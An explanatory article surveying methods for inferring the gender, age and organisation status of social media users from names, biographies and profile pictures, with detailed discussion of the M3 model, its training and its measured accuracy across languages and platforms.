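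Researchers can partly remedy this in two ways. They can accept only confident answers, such as those above 90%, but this would leave all the football-shirt accounts unclassified and lose the extra coverage. Alternatively, they can add up the probabilities without labelling individuals. In the example, 1,000 accounts that each have a 30% chance of belonging to a woman add up to 300 women, which is correct. However, this works only if the probabilities are accurate for those accounts, and it doesn't identify which accounts belong to women.

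Guesses based on faces can also rely on stereotypes. For example, both software and strangers mistake some women with short hair for men. But a method that uses only the face is less able to base its guesses on a person's hobbies.

### How much biographies and pictures add

Lupo and colleagues compared several classifiers on 1,119 Italian users, all with a picture and 46% with a biography. The classifiers included XLM, a language model that they trained further on their own dataset, and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model that they gave only a few examples. All the classifiers sorted users into M3's four age brackets.

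| Classifier | Evidence | Gender accuracy | Age accuracy | Age macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | none | 64.4% | 46.8% | 0.16 |
| M3 | biography | 67.7% | 16.4% | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 | biography | 72.8% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| XLM | biography | unclear | 52.2% | 0.33 |
| Face-based classifier | picture | 76.0% | 35.2% | 0.28 |
| M3 | biography and picture | 83.1% | 53.7% | 0.41 |
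| XLM | biography and tweets | 88.1% | 66.4% | 0.60 |

(The published gender scores for XLM with biographies alone include a macro-F1 higher than the accuracy, which is impossible with two classes.)

Biographies without a stated age were poor evidence of age. M3 and GPT-3.5 did much worse than a program that answered "40 or over" for everyone. XLM beat that program by only 5.4 percentage points, even though it was trained on similar users. One reason is that more than half of the users had no biography. The results might be better for a group in which everyone had one.

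Profile pictures raised M3's accuracy by 15 points for gender and 37 for age. The face-based classifier did worse than M3 with both fields, but this isn't a clean comparison of faces with whole pictures, because M3 also used biographies and its training data came largely from Twitter.

Tweets were the most useful addition for age, which fits the findings of Cesare and colleagues' review. Information about the account also helped a little. When Lupo and colleagues gave a larger version of XLM the display name, handle, year of joining, and numbers of tweets, followers and accounts followed, its age accuracy rose from 67.3% to 69.9%. Accepting only age guesses with a probability of at least 80% also improved the results, but halved the number of users they could classify.

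Results in one country may not carry over to another. Given the biographies and pictures of 388 German users, M3 chose the right age bracket for 31.7% of them. Always choosing the most common bracket would have been right for 51.3%.

### Recent results on faces

Software can now infer gender from a clear photograph of a face with few errors. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025), simple classifiers that used image features from general-purpose models were mostly about 99.9% accurate on a standard set of faces. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, Elobaid (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash identified gender correctly in about 97% of images from two video collections.

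Accuracy falls when less of the face is visible. *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (2026) tests CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption fits an image. CLIP was right for 92% to 96% of full faces, depending on its version, but for only 65% to 76% of pictures cropped to the area around the eyes. Most of the mistakes were on women. With most captions, CLIP recognised more than 95% of men from the cropped pictures but often fewer than 60% of women. A woman who hides the lower half of her face behind a scarf or a mug may therefore be more likely to be classified as a man.

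Age remains harder to infer. In Elobaid's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated age to within five years for 54% of people in one collection and 63% in the other. But estimates have improved over the past decade. In 2014, NIST, the US standards institute, found that the best specialised system was off by 4.3 years on average. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) gives a figure of 3.08 years from NIST's current tests. Errors are smaller still for some groups. One system was off by an average of 2.5 years for South Asian women, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. No system is best for every purpose, because the rankings change with age, demographic group and image resolution (Singal, 2026, *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends*).

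Vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, can estimate age without special training. Ren and colleagues tested 12 of them and 22 specialised models on the same 1,100 photographs. The vision-language models were off by 5.65 years on average and the specialised ones by 9.88. The gap between the best of each kind was smaller, with average errors of 4.32 years for Gemini 3 Flash and 5.10 for MiVOLO, a specialised model that uses the person's body as well as the face. All the specialised models were ones that anyone can download, so the comparison leaves out many of the commercial systems that NIST tests. *VLAgeBench* (Sajib, Morol and colleagues, 2026) tested older vision-language models on two collections of faces and found average errors between 3.4 and 7.6 years.

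An average error of four or five years matters most near the boundary between age brackets, especially at 18, because of online age limits. In tests by Ren and colleagues, the vision-language models mistook 16% to 29% of minors for adults, and most of the specialised models mistook at least 39%.

Profile pictures are also harder to classify than many test photographs. Wang and colleagues found that Face++ and Microsoft were about as good as M3 at classifying age from well-lit portraits of actors and public figures. On Twitter pictures, M3's F1 score was 0.16 higher than that of Face++ and 0.11 higher than Microsoft's. Those services are now old, but current systems still have to handle holiday snaps, poor lighting and strange angles.

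### Borrowed and artificial pictures

Even a perfect estimate describes the person in the picture, who may not be the account holder. Parents post their babies, fans post singers, and many people keep a photograph of themselves from ten years ago. If a mother uses a picture of her six-month-old son, software that correctly identifies his gender and age will get both wrong for her, although the picture does suggest that she is probably not elderly.

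*When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues, 2026) showed that vision-language models sometimes recognise a famous person and recall an age instead of estimating it from the face. Gemma 3 put Will Smith at 50 in a photograph taken when he was 32. Telling the models to ignore who the person was didn't help. The models also seem to mistake ordinary people for celebrities. The researchers tested 200 images of people who weren't celebrities, taken from a video platform, and found the pattern of internal activity that goes with recognising someone for 18% of the images in Qwen 3.5 and 11% in Gemma 4. Suppressing this pattern reduced the average error in age by about 11% across two standard sets of photographs.

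Editing can make a genuine portrait less reliable as evidence. A skin-smoothing filter removes wrinkles, so it will probably make an age estimate too low while leaving most signs of gender in place. Imgrund and colleagues tested cruder changes, such as blur and random noise. In one example, heavy noise changed the estimate for an unknown person by 35 years but left the estimate for Will Smith at 50. This shows that altering an image can greatly change the age estimate, although it isn't direct evidence about beauty filters.

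An AI-generated portrait may show someone who has never existed. If the face is realistic, a detector will find it and a classifier may assign it a gender and age with high confidence, so discarding uncertain predictions won't necessarily remove it. Whether the prediction is right depends on why the account owner chose the picture. If a 50-year-old woman has software draw her as an astronaut, the portrait will probably still look like a woman, but perhaps one of 35. Someone who wants to stay anonymous can generate a face of any age or gender. A face-based method may find nothing to classify in a cartoon, while a whole-image network will still predict a gender and age from the style of the drawing.

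People can also mislead the software without visibly changing their picture. Imgrund and colleagues could reliably alter the age estimates of every model they attacked by changing each pixel by less than one step on a 255-step brightness scale. Random changes of that size would have little effect, so a user would need software to calculate how to change each pixel.

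## Telling organisations from people

A classifier that can only output "woman" or "man" will assign one of those labels to a bakery's account. The label is meaningless, so researchers usually try to remove organisations before counting people.

Leaving organisations in a gender analysis can change the results a great deal. *Real-Time Inference of User Types* (Karbasian, Purohit and colleagues, 2018) studied #ILookLikeAnEngineer, a 2015 Twitter campaign about diversity in engineering. The researchers' software sorted the 13,270 accounts that took part into 6,362 women, 2,222 men and 4,686 organisations, so women made up 74% of the people. If the software had sorted every account into "woman" or "man", this figure could have been anywhere from 48%, with all the organisations counted as men, to 83%, with all of them counted as women. Organisations also held 76% of the top 25 places when the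 researchers ranked accounts by how many others retweeted, mentioned or replied to them.

Researchers don't always report how they dealt with this problem. *Methods and Annotated Data Sets Used to Predict the Gender and Age* (2024) reviews 74 studies of Twitter users. In 20 of them, the researchers removed organisations or bots by hand or with simple rules. In 39, they took other precautions, such as collecting only accounts with a self-reported age or gender. The remaining 15 give no details.

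### Humanizr

McCorriston, Jurgens and Ruths (2015) estimated in *Organizations are Users Too* that 9.4% of Twitter accounts belong to organisations. They picked account numbers at random, so that prolific accounts were no more likely to be selected than quiet ones, and kept accounts with at least 100 tweets and a biography in English. Three paid annotators then looked at each account's name, biography, picture and six recent tweets to decide whether it was controlled by an individual or by a group or organisation.

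The final dataset contains the 20,273 accounts on which all three annotators agreed, including 1,911 organisations. The annotators disagreed about 9.3% of accounts. Organisations would make up about 8.5% of active English-language accounts if none of the disputed accounts belonged to organisations, and about 18% if all of them did.

McCorriston and colleagues used these labels to train a classifier called Humanizr, which works mainly from an account's 200 most recent tweets. It measures which words and hashtags the account uses most, and how often the account posts links, mentions other users or retweets them. It also measures how often new words appear, because the researchers expected organisations to write about a narrower range of subjects. Its only inputs from outside the tweets are a few simple measures, such as the length of the biography and the ratio of followers to accounts followed.

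Humanizr classified 98.6% of people correctly but only 66.0% of organisations. A version trained on equal numbers of each found 89.4% of organisations but mistook about 12% of people for organisations. On a random sample of Twitter, where people outnumber organisations nearly ten to one, more than half of the accounts it flagged as organisations would belong to people.

Both versions worked well with 100 tweets or more. With fewer, the version trained on the natural mix of accounts missed many more organisations, and with no tweets it found few of them, so it is a poor choice for the many accounts that rarely post.

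### Using the profile instead

Wood-Doughty and colleagues' classifier needs only the profile information that comes with a single tweet. A convolutional network processes the account's name, and further layers combine its output with other cues. These include whether the biography contains words like "my", which suggest a person, or "our", which suggest an organisation. They also include repeated punctuation such as "!!", the ratio of followers to accounts followed, the number of tweets, and whether Twitter had verified the account.

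"Profile" therefore means something broader here than the name, handle, biography and picture. The classifier requires the account's post and follower counts, but it doesn't use the content of the posts or the picture.

To get enough training data without paying annotators, Wood-Doughty and colleagues used the lists in which Twitter users group the accounts they read. They searched for lists with words like "companies" or "friends" in their descriptions, and about 250 of these gave them 28,000 organisations and 19,000 people. They added 161,000 users whose profiles linked to LinkedIn, all of whom they assumed were people. When they checked samples of the labels, they found that 98% of 200 from the lists and all 100 from LinkedIn were right.

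These accounts aren't typical, however. Organisations that appear on lists are probably better known than most, and people who link to LinkedIn probably have more professional profiles. The classifier may therefore do worse on obscure clubs, or on people who use Twitter only to talk about football.

On a test set with the natural mix of accounts, the network was right 94.6% of the time and Humanizr 94.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Always answering "individual" would have been right 89.5% of the time. On equal numbers of people and organisations, Humanizr had a clearer lead, with 89.6% against 85.8%.

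In *A Simple Language Independent Approach for Distinguishing Individuals on Social Media*, Piao (2021) tested the same tool on 15,809 of the accounts that McCorriston and colleagues had labelled. The tool was again 94% accurate, but it found only 55% of the organisations. Piao's own classifier uses the profile picture if there is one, and otherwise uses the handle and account details such as the number of followers.

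| Evidence | Share of organisations found (recall) | Share of flags that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Wood-Doughty and colleagues' tool | 55% | 82% |
| Picture, with handle and account details as a fallback | 78% | 71% |
| Picture only | 68% | 73% |
| Handle and account details | 43% | 72% |
| Account details only | 27% | 64% |
| Handle only | 31% | 46% |

The profile picture is the most useful of these cues because organisations tend to use a logo and people tend to show a face. Karbasian and colleagues found that a classifier using only the picture identified organisations better than Humanizr did, with an F1 score of 0.92 against 0.85 on the engineering campaign. Their classifier had an advantage because it was trained on other accounts from the same campaign.

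Later classifiers have higher reported accuracy. Çetinkaya, Gürlek and colleagues (2022), in *Twitter account classification using account metadata*, reached 97.4% without using tweets. They trained and tested their classifier on different parts of the same collection of accounts, so its accuracy may be lower on other accounts, and the figure isn't directly comparable with the 94.6%.

### How many flags are right

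M3 did better than either older tool on the accounts from McCorriston and colleagues. Wang and colleagues report that it classified 80.7% of organisations and 98.6% of people correctly. These figures don't directly tell a researcher how far to trust a flag, because that also depends on the base rate. For 10,000 accounts, of which 940 belong to organisations:

- M3 finds 940 × 0.807 ≈ 759 organisations.
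- It wrongly flags 9,060 × 0.014 ≈ 127 people.
- The share of flags that are right is 759 ÷ (759 + 127) ≈ 86%.

If the researcher deletes every flagged account, 9,114 remain, including 181 organisations that M3 missed. Doing so reduces the share of organisations from 9.4% to 2.0% but also removes 1.4% of the people.

The result is different for other groups of accounts, even if M3's error rates stay the same:

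| Organisations per 10,000 accounts | Flags that are right | Organisations among the accounts left |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 0.2% |
| 940 | 86% | 2.0% |
| 3,500 | 97% | 9.5% |

The last row has roughly the same share of organisations as the engineering campaign. Nearly all of M3's flags there are correct, but it misses so many organisations that they are as common after filtering as in an unfiltered random sample. In the first row, which could describe accounts after one round of filtering, most of the accounts that M3 flags belong to people.

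Researchers can also set a probability threshold for removing accounts that M3 classifies as organisations. *Election Polls on Social Media* (2024) removed accounts only if their probability of being an organisation was above 0.90. A high threshold removes fewer people by mistake but leaves more organisations in the data.

Some researchers add their own rules to a classifier's results. In *Comparing methods for creating a national random sample of twitter users*, Alizadeh, Zare and colleagues (2024) removed accounts that M3 classified as organisations, verified accounts, and accounts whose biography contained a word from a list. The list includes "company", "charity" and "magazine", but also "actor", "secretary" and "member", because they wanted to exclude public figures too. These words would also exclude private individuals, such as someone who describes themselves as a school secretary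 or a member of a choir.

### Accounts that are hard to classify

McCorriston and colleagues' annotators agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues' annotators scored about 0.75 on a similar scale. They saw profiles in 32 languages, but no tweets. Many disagreements probably also arise because "organisation" can refer either to who controls an account or to what it represents.

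These two meanings conflict for a sole trader. Suppose that Pete, an invented plumber, runs an account called "Pete's Plumbing", with a tap as its picture and the biography "We cover all of Leeds". One individual controls the account, so by the definition that McCorriston and colleagues gave their annotators it is personal. But it represents a business, and software will probably label it an organisation because of the logo and the "we". A study of opinions about the local water company should count Pete as a person, while a study of advertising should count him as a business. (The distinction also matters legally, since data protection law generally protects people and not companies.)

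An activist group run by one person raises the same problem. "Save Elm Road Library" may have hundreds of supporters or only one, and the profile could look identical. Large movements can be difficult for a different reason. *Climate Policy Elites' Twitter Interactions across Nine Countries* (2024) separates an organisation's main account from those of its subunits, executives and other members. This is harder for a group like Extinction Rebellion because it has no clear leader or executive team.

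Staff accounts are usually personal, even when they are mostly about work. *My Views Do Not Reflect Those of My Employer* (2024) found that the official accounts of companies, government bodies and scientific organisations were more active on average than the personal accounts of people who belonged to them. The difference was smallest among non-governmental organisations. A classifier that can only label an account as a person or an organisation cannot record that a chief executive's account is partly personal and partly a company channel.

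Parody accounts often copy the look of an organisation. *The Structure of Participation and Attention in Arabic-Language Hezbollah Discourse on X* (2026) labelled accounts as media if the display name, handle or biography contained words such as "channel" or "newspaper". This rule also caught parodies, so some labels had to be corrected by hand. Fan pages can cause the opposite mistake. If a fan club uses a singer's name and photograph, software may classify the account as a person and assign it the singer's gender and age.

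Whether an account is a bot is a separate question, because a bot can pose as a person or an organisation. Wang and colleagues gave their annotators a single "non-person" option for organisations and bots, while *Organization, Bot, or Human* treats them as separate classes. *Negative affect variability differs between anxiety and depression on social media* used M3 to remove organisations and Botometer to remove bots.

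A profile is weak evidence of whether an account is a bot. *MAG-Bot* (2026) uses a language model to detect bots from profiles and tweets, and warns it not to assume that a sparse profile belongs to a bot or that a coherent persona belongs to a human. People can also run accounts under a false identity. *Keeping it Authentic* (2024) describes a network of trolls in which some accounts posed as news outlets or other organisations, and others as individuals. If a classifier labels a fake newspaper an organisation, it is correct only about what the account pretends to be.

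Some profiles also contain too little information to tell organisations from people. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to infer people's occupations from their biographies, with instructions to answer "NA" if the biography was uninformative or the user wasn't an individual human. This is enough to keep companies out of a study of occupations, but it can't show how many companies there were, because a person who wrote only "living my best life" would also get "NA".

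### What verification marks changed

A blue mark on Twitter originally meant that the company had checked the account holder's identity. About 300,000 accounts had the original mark, according to Fortune (2023). They included Beyoncé and Pope Francis, but also national parks and the transit systems of San Francisco and Paris. The mark therefore didn't separate people from organisations, although it did show that an account was unlikely to belong to a private individual. In November 2022 Twitter began selling the mark to subscribers without checking their identity, and in April 2023 it began removing the old marks.

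The platform, now called X, has since replaced this system with several marks. X describes them as follows:

| Mark | Meaning | Whose account it can be |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | The account has a paid subscription and meets X's eligibility rules | A person or an organisation |
| Gold, with a square picture | X recognises it as an official organisation account through a paid business plan | An organisation |
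| Grey | The account represents a government or multilateral body, or an official | A person or an organisation |
| Small copy of an organisation's picture | The account has a link to that organisation | A person or an organisation |

X's *About grey checkmark* lists heads of state, their deputies and their spouses among the people who qualify for the grey mark.

The change in the blue mark has confused human readers as well. *Renting credibility* (Samyn and Rossetti, 2026) warns that scammers can exploit people who still trust it. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because users could buy the mark without any verification (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The Commission accepted X's compliance plan in July 2026 (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services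 Act*, 2026). Elon Musk is still trying to overturn the fine, with support from the US government (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

After this change, rules from before 2023 may no longer work. Wood-Doughty and colleagues and Piao used verification as a cue, so their classifiers learned from a mark that now means something else. Alizadeh and colleagues collected their data in September and October 2022, shortly before Twitter began selling the mark. If they removed every account with a blue mark today, they would exclude ordinary subscribers and keep any celebrities who don't pay.

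The gold mark is much better evidence that an account belongs to an organisation, but its absence is only weak evidence that the account belongs to a person, because many small charities and clubs won't pay for one. X also lets users label their own accounts as parody, fan or commentary accounts, or choose a professional category such as "coffee shop". These labels could settle some of the hard cases, though X doesn't control which professional category people choose, so an individual could choose "coffee shop" too.

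## Combining all four fields: the M3 model

The cues in a profile change each other's meaning, as when a logo makes "Marlene K." look like a catering firm. If a researcher runs separate classifiers on the name and picture and averages their answers, the name counts for just as much next to a logo as next to a portrait. M3 feeds all four fields into a single neural network, which can learn from examples how the cues work together. Wang and colleagues released it in 2019, and Lupo and colleagues describe it as one of the most popular tools for this task.

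### From a profile to three answers

M3 consists of several smaller networks joined together, and Marlene's profile can show what each one does.

A neural network can only do arithmetic, so M3 first replaces each character with a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts these numbers until characters that provide similar evidence have similar embeddings. For display names and biographies, M3 has a separate embedding for each of the 3,000 most common characters in its training data. It represents rarer characters only by their general type, such as "letter" or "symbol". For handles, it needs embeddings only for the basic Latin letters, digits and a few symbols.

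M3 attaches a second list of numbers to every character to represent the profile's language. This lets it treat "Jean" differently in French and English. A separate program guesses the language from the biography or from tweets, so a little information from outside the four fields can reach M3. Languages that M3 doesn't cover, such as Japanese, all share one code.

Each text field then goes into its own long short-term memory network, or LSTM. An LSTM reads one character at a time and keeps a memory, which is another list of numbers. After each character, it updates every number in the memory by the same rule:

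new memory = f × old memory + i × new information

The network calculates f and i, which lie between 0 and 1, from the current character and what it has read so far. If f is close to 1 and i is close to 0, the memory hardly changes. If f is close to 0, the network forgets what it had stored. Suppose that one number in the memory is 0.8 after "Marlen", and that the final "e" produces an f of 0.9, an i of 0.5 and new information of 0.4. The new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.92. (These figures are invented, and in a real network a single number in the memory rarely has a meaning that a person could name.)

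M3's LSTMs process each field forwards and backwards, which is useful for names because both ends can be informative. They have two layers, and the second takes the output of the first as its input. They produce three lists of numbers, which summarise "Marlene K.", "marlene_k71" and the sentence about the choir and the runner beans.

The picture goes to DenseNet, which scans it with small filters in many layers. Each layer receives the output of earlier layers as well as the one directly before it, which is all a layer in a simpler network would receive. The last layers can therefore use fine details, such as the texture of grey hair, together with larger shapes, such as a marrow.

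M3 joins the four summaries and passes them through two dense layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. Each layer has 2,048 outputs, so the second alone contains about 4.2 million weights. An operation called ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero. Without this step, the network could only add up the cues and could not learn that "Marlene K." means something different next to a logo.

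Finally, three separate output layers turn the same 2,048 numbers into probabilities for gender, for the four age brackets (18 or under, 19 to 29, 30 to 39, and 40 or over) and for organisation status. Training one network on several tasks is called multi-task learning, and it helps because features learned for one task can be useful for another. For example, the features of names and faces that M3 learns from the many gender labels can also help it predict age.

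Wang, in *M3-Inference*, the guide to the released software, gives two sample results:

| Sample account | Gender | Age | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | man, 99.3% | 40 or over, 68.3% | 75.1% |
| Second | woman, 98.7% | 30 to 39, 98.4% | 0.02% |

The first account is probably an organisation, in which case a researcher should ignore its gender and age.

How accounts like this one are classified depends on the researcher's threshold. Under a 50% threshold, the account is an organisation. Under the 90% threshold from the study of election polls, it stays in the data as a man over 40. *Characterization of Anorexia Nervosa on Social Media* describes a third rule, under which an account is an organisation only if its organisation probability is above 70% and also higher than its probabilities for "man" and "woman". The account meets the first condition but not the second, so it would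 again count as a man. This rule is questionable because M3's gender probabilities assume that the account belongs to a person. An account can therefore have a very high probability for "man" and also a fairly high probability of being an organisation.

### Making more training data

Wang and colleagues wrote their pattern rules for stated ages and genders in only five languages, and most of the matching profiles were in English. M3 was meant to work in 32 languages spoken in and around Europe, including Welsh and Maltese. Labelled organisations were also scarce. The researchers found 59,920 through 676 Twitter lists of charities, clubs, companies and local services.

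They produced many more labels by co-training, which takes advantage of the fact that a profile often shows the same person in both a picture and words:

1. They trained the picture network on accounts and photographs that already had labels.
2. They ran it on 37 million unlabelled profiles and kept its confident guesses. The threshold was a probability of 90% for gender and organisation status, and 70% for age.
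3. They used these guesses as labels for the text of the same profiles, and trained the text networks on them together with the original labelled text.
4. They used the text networks to label more profiles, with a threshold of 90% for all three attributes.
5. They trained the full model on the original labels and all the confident guesses.

An invented example is a Slovenian profile with a clear photograph of a woman of about 60 and the biography "Babica, vrtnarka", meaning "Grandmother, gardener". None of the pattern rules work on Slovenian. But if the picture network gives "woman" 96% and "40 or over" 75%, the text networks receive an example that associates "babica" with older women. They may later process another profile that contains "babica" but has a picture of a cat. If their predictions are confident enough, that profile becomes a training example for the full model, even though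 the picture network alone could have inferred little from it.

Wang and colleagues began with pictures because faces look much the same whatever language people write in. They used a lower threshold for age in pictures after checking the quality of early guesses. They found age easier to predict from text, so they could set a higher threshold there and still get plenty of new examples.

Co-training can also spread mistakes. If the picture network confidently classifies women with short hair as men, the text networks will learn from profiles that label those women as men. A high threshold removes low-confidence predictions, but not confident errors. It also favours people who are easy to classify, such as those with a clear portrait.

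Wang and colleagues created further examples by translating biographies word by word with a bilingual dictionary, because online translation services would have been too slow and expensive for millions of biographies. They kept a translation if the dictionary covered at least 80% of the words. For Marlene's ten-word biography, it would have to cover at least eight.

The translations can be clumsy. In German, the "runner" in her "runner beans" might become the word for an athlete. Wang and colleagues found that many translated biographies were still reasonable, because people tend to write lists of nouns instead of full sentences. A subtler problem is that translation can add a gender. German has separate words for a female nurse ("Krankenschwester") and a male one ("Krankenpfleger"), and a dictionary may offer only the first. If a man describes himself as a nurse, his translated biography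 would then be a training example that associates "Krankenschwester" with men.

The table shows how many labels each stage contributed, in millions:

| Stage | Gender | Age | Organisation status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 3.98 | 1.20 | 0.06 |
| Added from pictures | 2.26 | 0.62 | 6.31 |
| Added by translation | 5.74 | 1.54 | 4.74 |
| Added from text | 8.28 | 0.78 | 11.87 |
| Published total | 14.53 | 2.61 | 23.86 |

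(The columns don't add up to the published totals. For gender and age, the totals match if the translated examples are left out, but the total for organisation status doesn't match either way.)

Organisation status depended most heavily on the extra labels. Only about one in 400 of its labels were original, and the rest came from the networks' predictions or from translation. The published total for age is only 2.61 million, even with the extra labels, because few people state their age and the networks rarely predicted it with high confidence.

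### Training with missing fields

A network trained only on complete profiles may do badly on accounts with no biography or picture, or rely so heavily on one field that it learns little from the others. Wang and colleagues addressed both problems with modality dropout, hiding each of the four fields at random during training with a probability of 0.25. They replaced a hidden picture with random numbers and a hidden text field with a special "empty" embedding.

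If training hides each field independently, the network receives all four in 0.75⁴, or about 32%, of examples. In the rest, it must use whichever fields remain. When Marlene's picture is missing, for instance, it can still learn from the mention of her grandchildren, and when her biography is missing, it can learn from her grey hair. The full model was trained for five rounds with fields hidden, then three with all fields visible. Each round contained 1.28 million examples, with equal numbers for gender, age and organisation status so that the smaller age dataset had as much influence as the others.

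The released software also includes a text-only version for researchers who have no pictures. Wang's guide warns that it may be less accurate than the full model.

### Scores in 32 languages

Wang and colleagues ran two main tests. One used held-out accounts, mostly in English, with the same kinds of labels as the training data. The other used profiles in all 32 languages, up to 200 in each. Three annotators judged each of these profiles from its name, handle, biography and picture, and the researchers kept the 4,732 on which at least two agreed. The annotators often disagreed about age.

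On the multilingual test, M3 had a high macro-F1 for both gender (0.915) and organisation status (0.898). Its macro-F1 for age was 0.425, which is harder to interpret.

Giving every profile the same age bracket scored 0.187, so M3 did more than twice as well by this measure. But macro-F1 heavily penalises a program that always gives the same answer, because its F1 is zero for the other three brackets. An average of 0.187 over four brackets means an F1 of about 0.75 for the chosen bracket. That is possible only if about 60% of the profiles belonged in that bracket, so the program was right about age for roughly three users in five despite its very low macro-F1.

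M3's higher score shows that it found some of the people in the smaller age brackets, but it wasn't necessarily right much more often. *Predicting the Demographics of Twitter Users with Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Tonglet, Jehoul and colleagues) reports results for users in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. M3's macro-F1 for age was 0.373, compared with 0.171 for always answering "40 or over", and its accuracy was 55.5%, compared with 51.9%. M3 is therefore much better than the constant answer for a researcher who wants to know whether a sample contains any teenagers, but only slightly better for one who wants to know Marlene's age.

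### What each part contributes

To find out which parts of M3 matter, Wang and colleagues removed some of them and repeated the tests, a procedure called an ablation study. These are the macro-F1 scores on the multilingual test:

| Version | Gender | Age | Organisation status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full M3 | 0.915 | 0.425 | 0.898 |
| Picture only | 0.837 | 0.359 | 0.892 |
| Text only | 0.862 | 0.372 | 0.822 |
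| All fields, without co-training or translation | 0.875 | 0.325 | 0.660 |
| Random answers | 0.494 | 0.211 | 0.466 |
| Always the same answer | 0.334 | 0.187 | 0.210 |

(The published name for the last row is "majority", but always choosing the more common of two classes scores at least 0.33. The 0.210 for organisation status suggests a program that always chose the less common class, with about 27% of the profiles.)

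Removing the text lowers the score by 0.078 for gender and 0.066 for age, while removing the picture lowers each by 0.053. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing text lowers performance the most. For organisation status, however, removing the text lowers the score by only 0.006, while removing the picture lowers it by 0.076. When the picture shows a logo, the name and biography add almost nothing. This fits Piao's later finding that the picture was the most useful cue for telling organisations from people.

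Pictures mattered much less for gender in the mostly English test, where the text-only version scored 0.905, the picture-only version 0.743 and the full model 0.918. This may be because the pattern rules had selected people who write about themselves in a revealing way. If "mother" is masked in "mother of two wonderful kids", the remaining words are still a clue. Another possible reason is that the annotators in the multilingual test had looked at the pictures when they chose the labels, which gave an advantage to a network that used the same pictures. Neither test shows exactly how much a picture would help with an ordinary account whose owner's gender is known independently.

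Combining text fields also helps. In a separate test on gender, M3 scored 0.828 with only the display name, about the same as the specialised name classifier GenderPerformr, which scored 0.835. The tools by Knowles and colleagues and by Jaech and Ostendorf scored 0.781 and 0.763. Adding the handle and biography raised M3's score to 0.907. Researchers therefore gain little from M3 unless they have the rest of the profile as well as the name.

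Without co-training and translation, M3's organisation score on the multilingual test falls from 0.898 to 0.660, even though the model still uses all four fields. Its age score falls by 0.100 and its gender score by 0.040. The picture-only version, trained with the extra examples, scores 0.892 for organisation status, so the variety of the training data matters more for this task than the number of fields.

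Co-training and translation had mixed effects on the mostly English test. The score for organisation status fell from 0.917 to 0.898, but gender stayed at 0.918 and age improved from 0.449 to 0.522. Wang and colleagues' statement that the methods reduced performance there is therefore supported only for organisation status. They removed both methods at once, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from each. Co-training probably mattered more for organisations because it supplied most of the extra labels.

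### M3 since 2019

M3 is now an old model, but researchers still use it. In *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) applied it to nearly 40,000 French Twitter users who followed politicians. M3 classified 17% of the accounts as organisations and 72.1% of the remaining users as men. In *Who Belongs Together?*, Adleyba and Varol (2026) used it on Bluesky, where people share "starter packs" of accounts for newcomers to follow. With data covering about 145,000 accounts, they examined whether people who make these packs tend to choose others of the same age and gender. The answer varied with the characteristic and the topic of the pack.

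Part of M3's appeal is convenience. The code is on the GitHub page of the Agenda Setting in the EU project, and anyone can install it with one command. *Twitter Demographer* describes a toolkit that combines M3 with software for finding locations, detecting hate speech and identifying topics. M3 also works on accounts from other platforms, as long as the researcher supplies the fields in the right format.

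However, the published scores are for Twitter, and they don't show how well M3 works on Bluesky. M3's training data is also old. Wang and colleagues drew their labelled users from a sample of Twitter between 2014 and 2017, when most people called Mia were children or teenagers. Many Mias are now in their twenties, so M3 will probably put some of them in too young an age bracket. Other researchers can't update M3 by repeating its training, because terms of service prevent Wang and colleagues from releasing the data.

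Some health researchers use the text-only version of M3 and check it themselves. *Differential Analysis of Age, Gender, Race, Sentiment, and Emotion in Substance Use* describes a check on 50 known Twitter users, so each mistake changes the accuracy by two percentage points. *Intersection of Big Five Personality Traits and Substance Use on Social Media* gives accuracies of 95% for gender and 89% for age. The age figure is far higher than the 55.5% in Flanders, where M3 could also use the picture. A check can produce a figure this high if most of the people in it are in one age bracket or mention their age, so it isn't a reliable guide to M3's accuracy on ordinary accounts.

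Other researchers can also misquote M3's scores. *Exploring public sentiment and vaccination uptake of COVID-19 vaccines in England* gives 0.915 as the overall macro-F1, but this is the score for gender alone. The paper does mention that M3 is much weaker on age.

### Newer classifiers

Researchers have developed several alternatives that need less training data or use more of each account. Tonglet and colleagues wanted a method for Flanders, which has too few Twitter users to train something like M3 from scratch. They started with rough rules, each of which produces either a possible label or none. The rules draw on a dictionary of first names, keywords such as "he/him", patterns for stated ages, and software that classifies pictures. A statistical model then combines the labels and weights each rule based on how the rules overlap and conflict.

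The rules assigned a gender to 81.5% of about 27,000 users, but an age to only 4.5%. To classify the rest, Tonglet and colleagues trained another classifier on the users who had labels. It used their tweets, the celebrities they followed and details such as how long they had been on Twitter, which helped predict age. A second statistical model then combined this classifier's predictions with those from the rules. Training takes minutes, and a researcher can change the age brackets by rewriting the rules. The method still depends on M3 to detect company accounts.

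M3's list of languages is less useful outside Europe. *Large-Scale Demographic Inference of Social Media Users in a Low-Resource Scenario* covers 1.8 million Nigerian Twitter users. It describes a method that matches names to a list and then uses the connections between accounts to classify more people.

The next table compares M3 with newer methods on the same users. All the scores are macro-F1.

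| Users | Newer method | Gender: M3 | Gender: newer | Age: M3 | Age: newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | XLM with biography and tweets | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| German | XLM with biography and tweets | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
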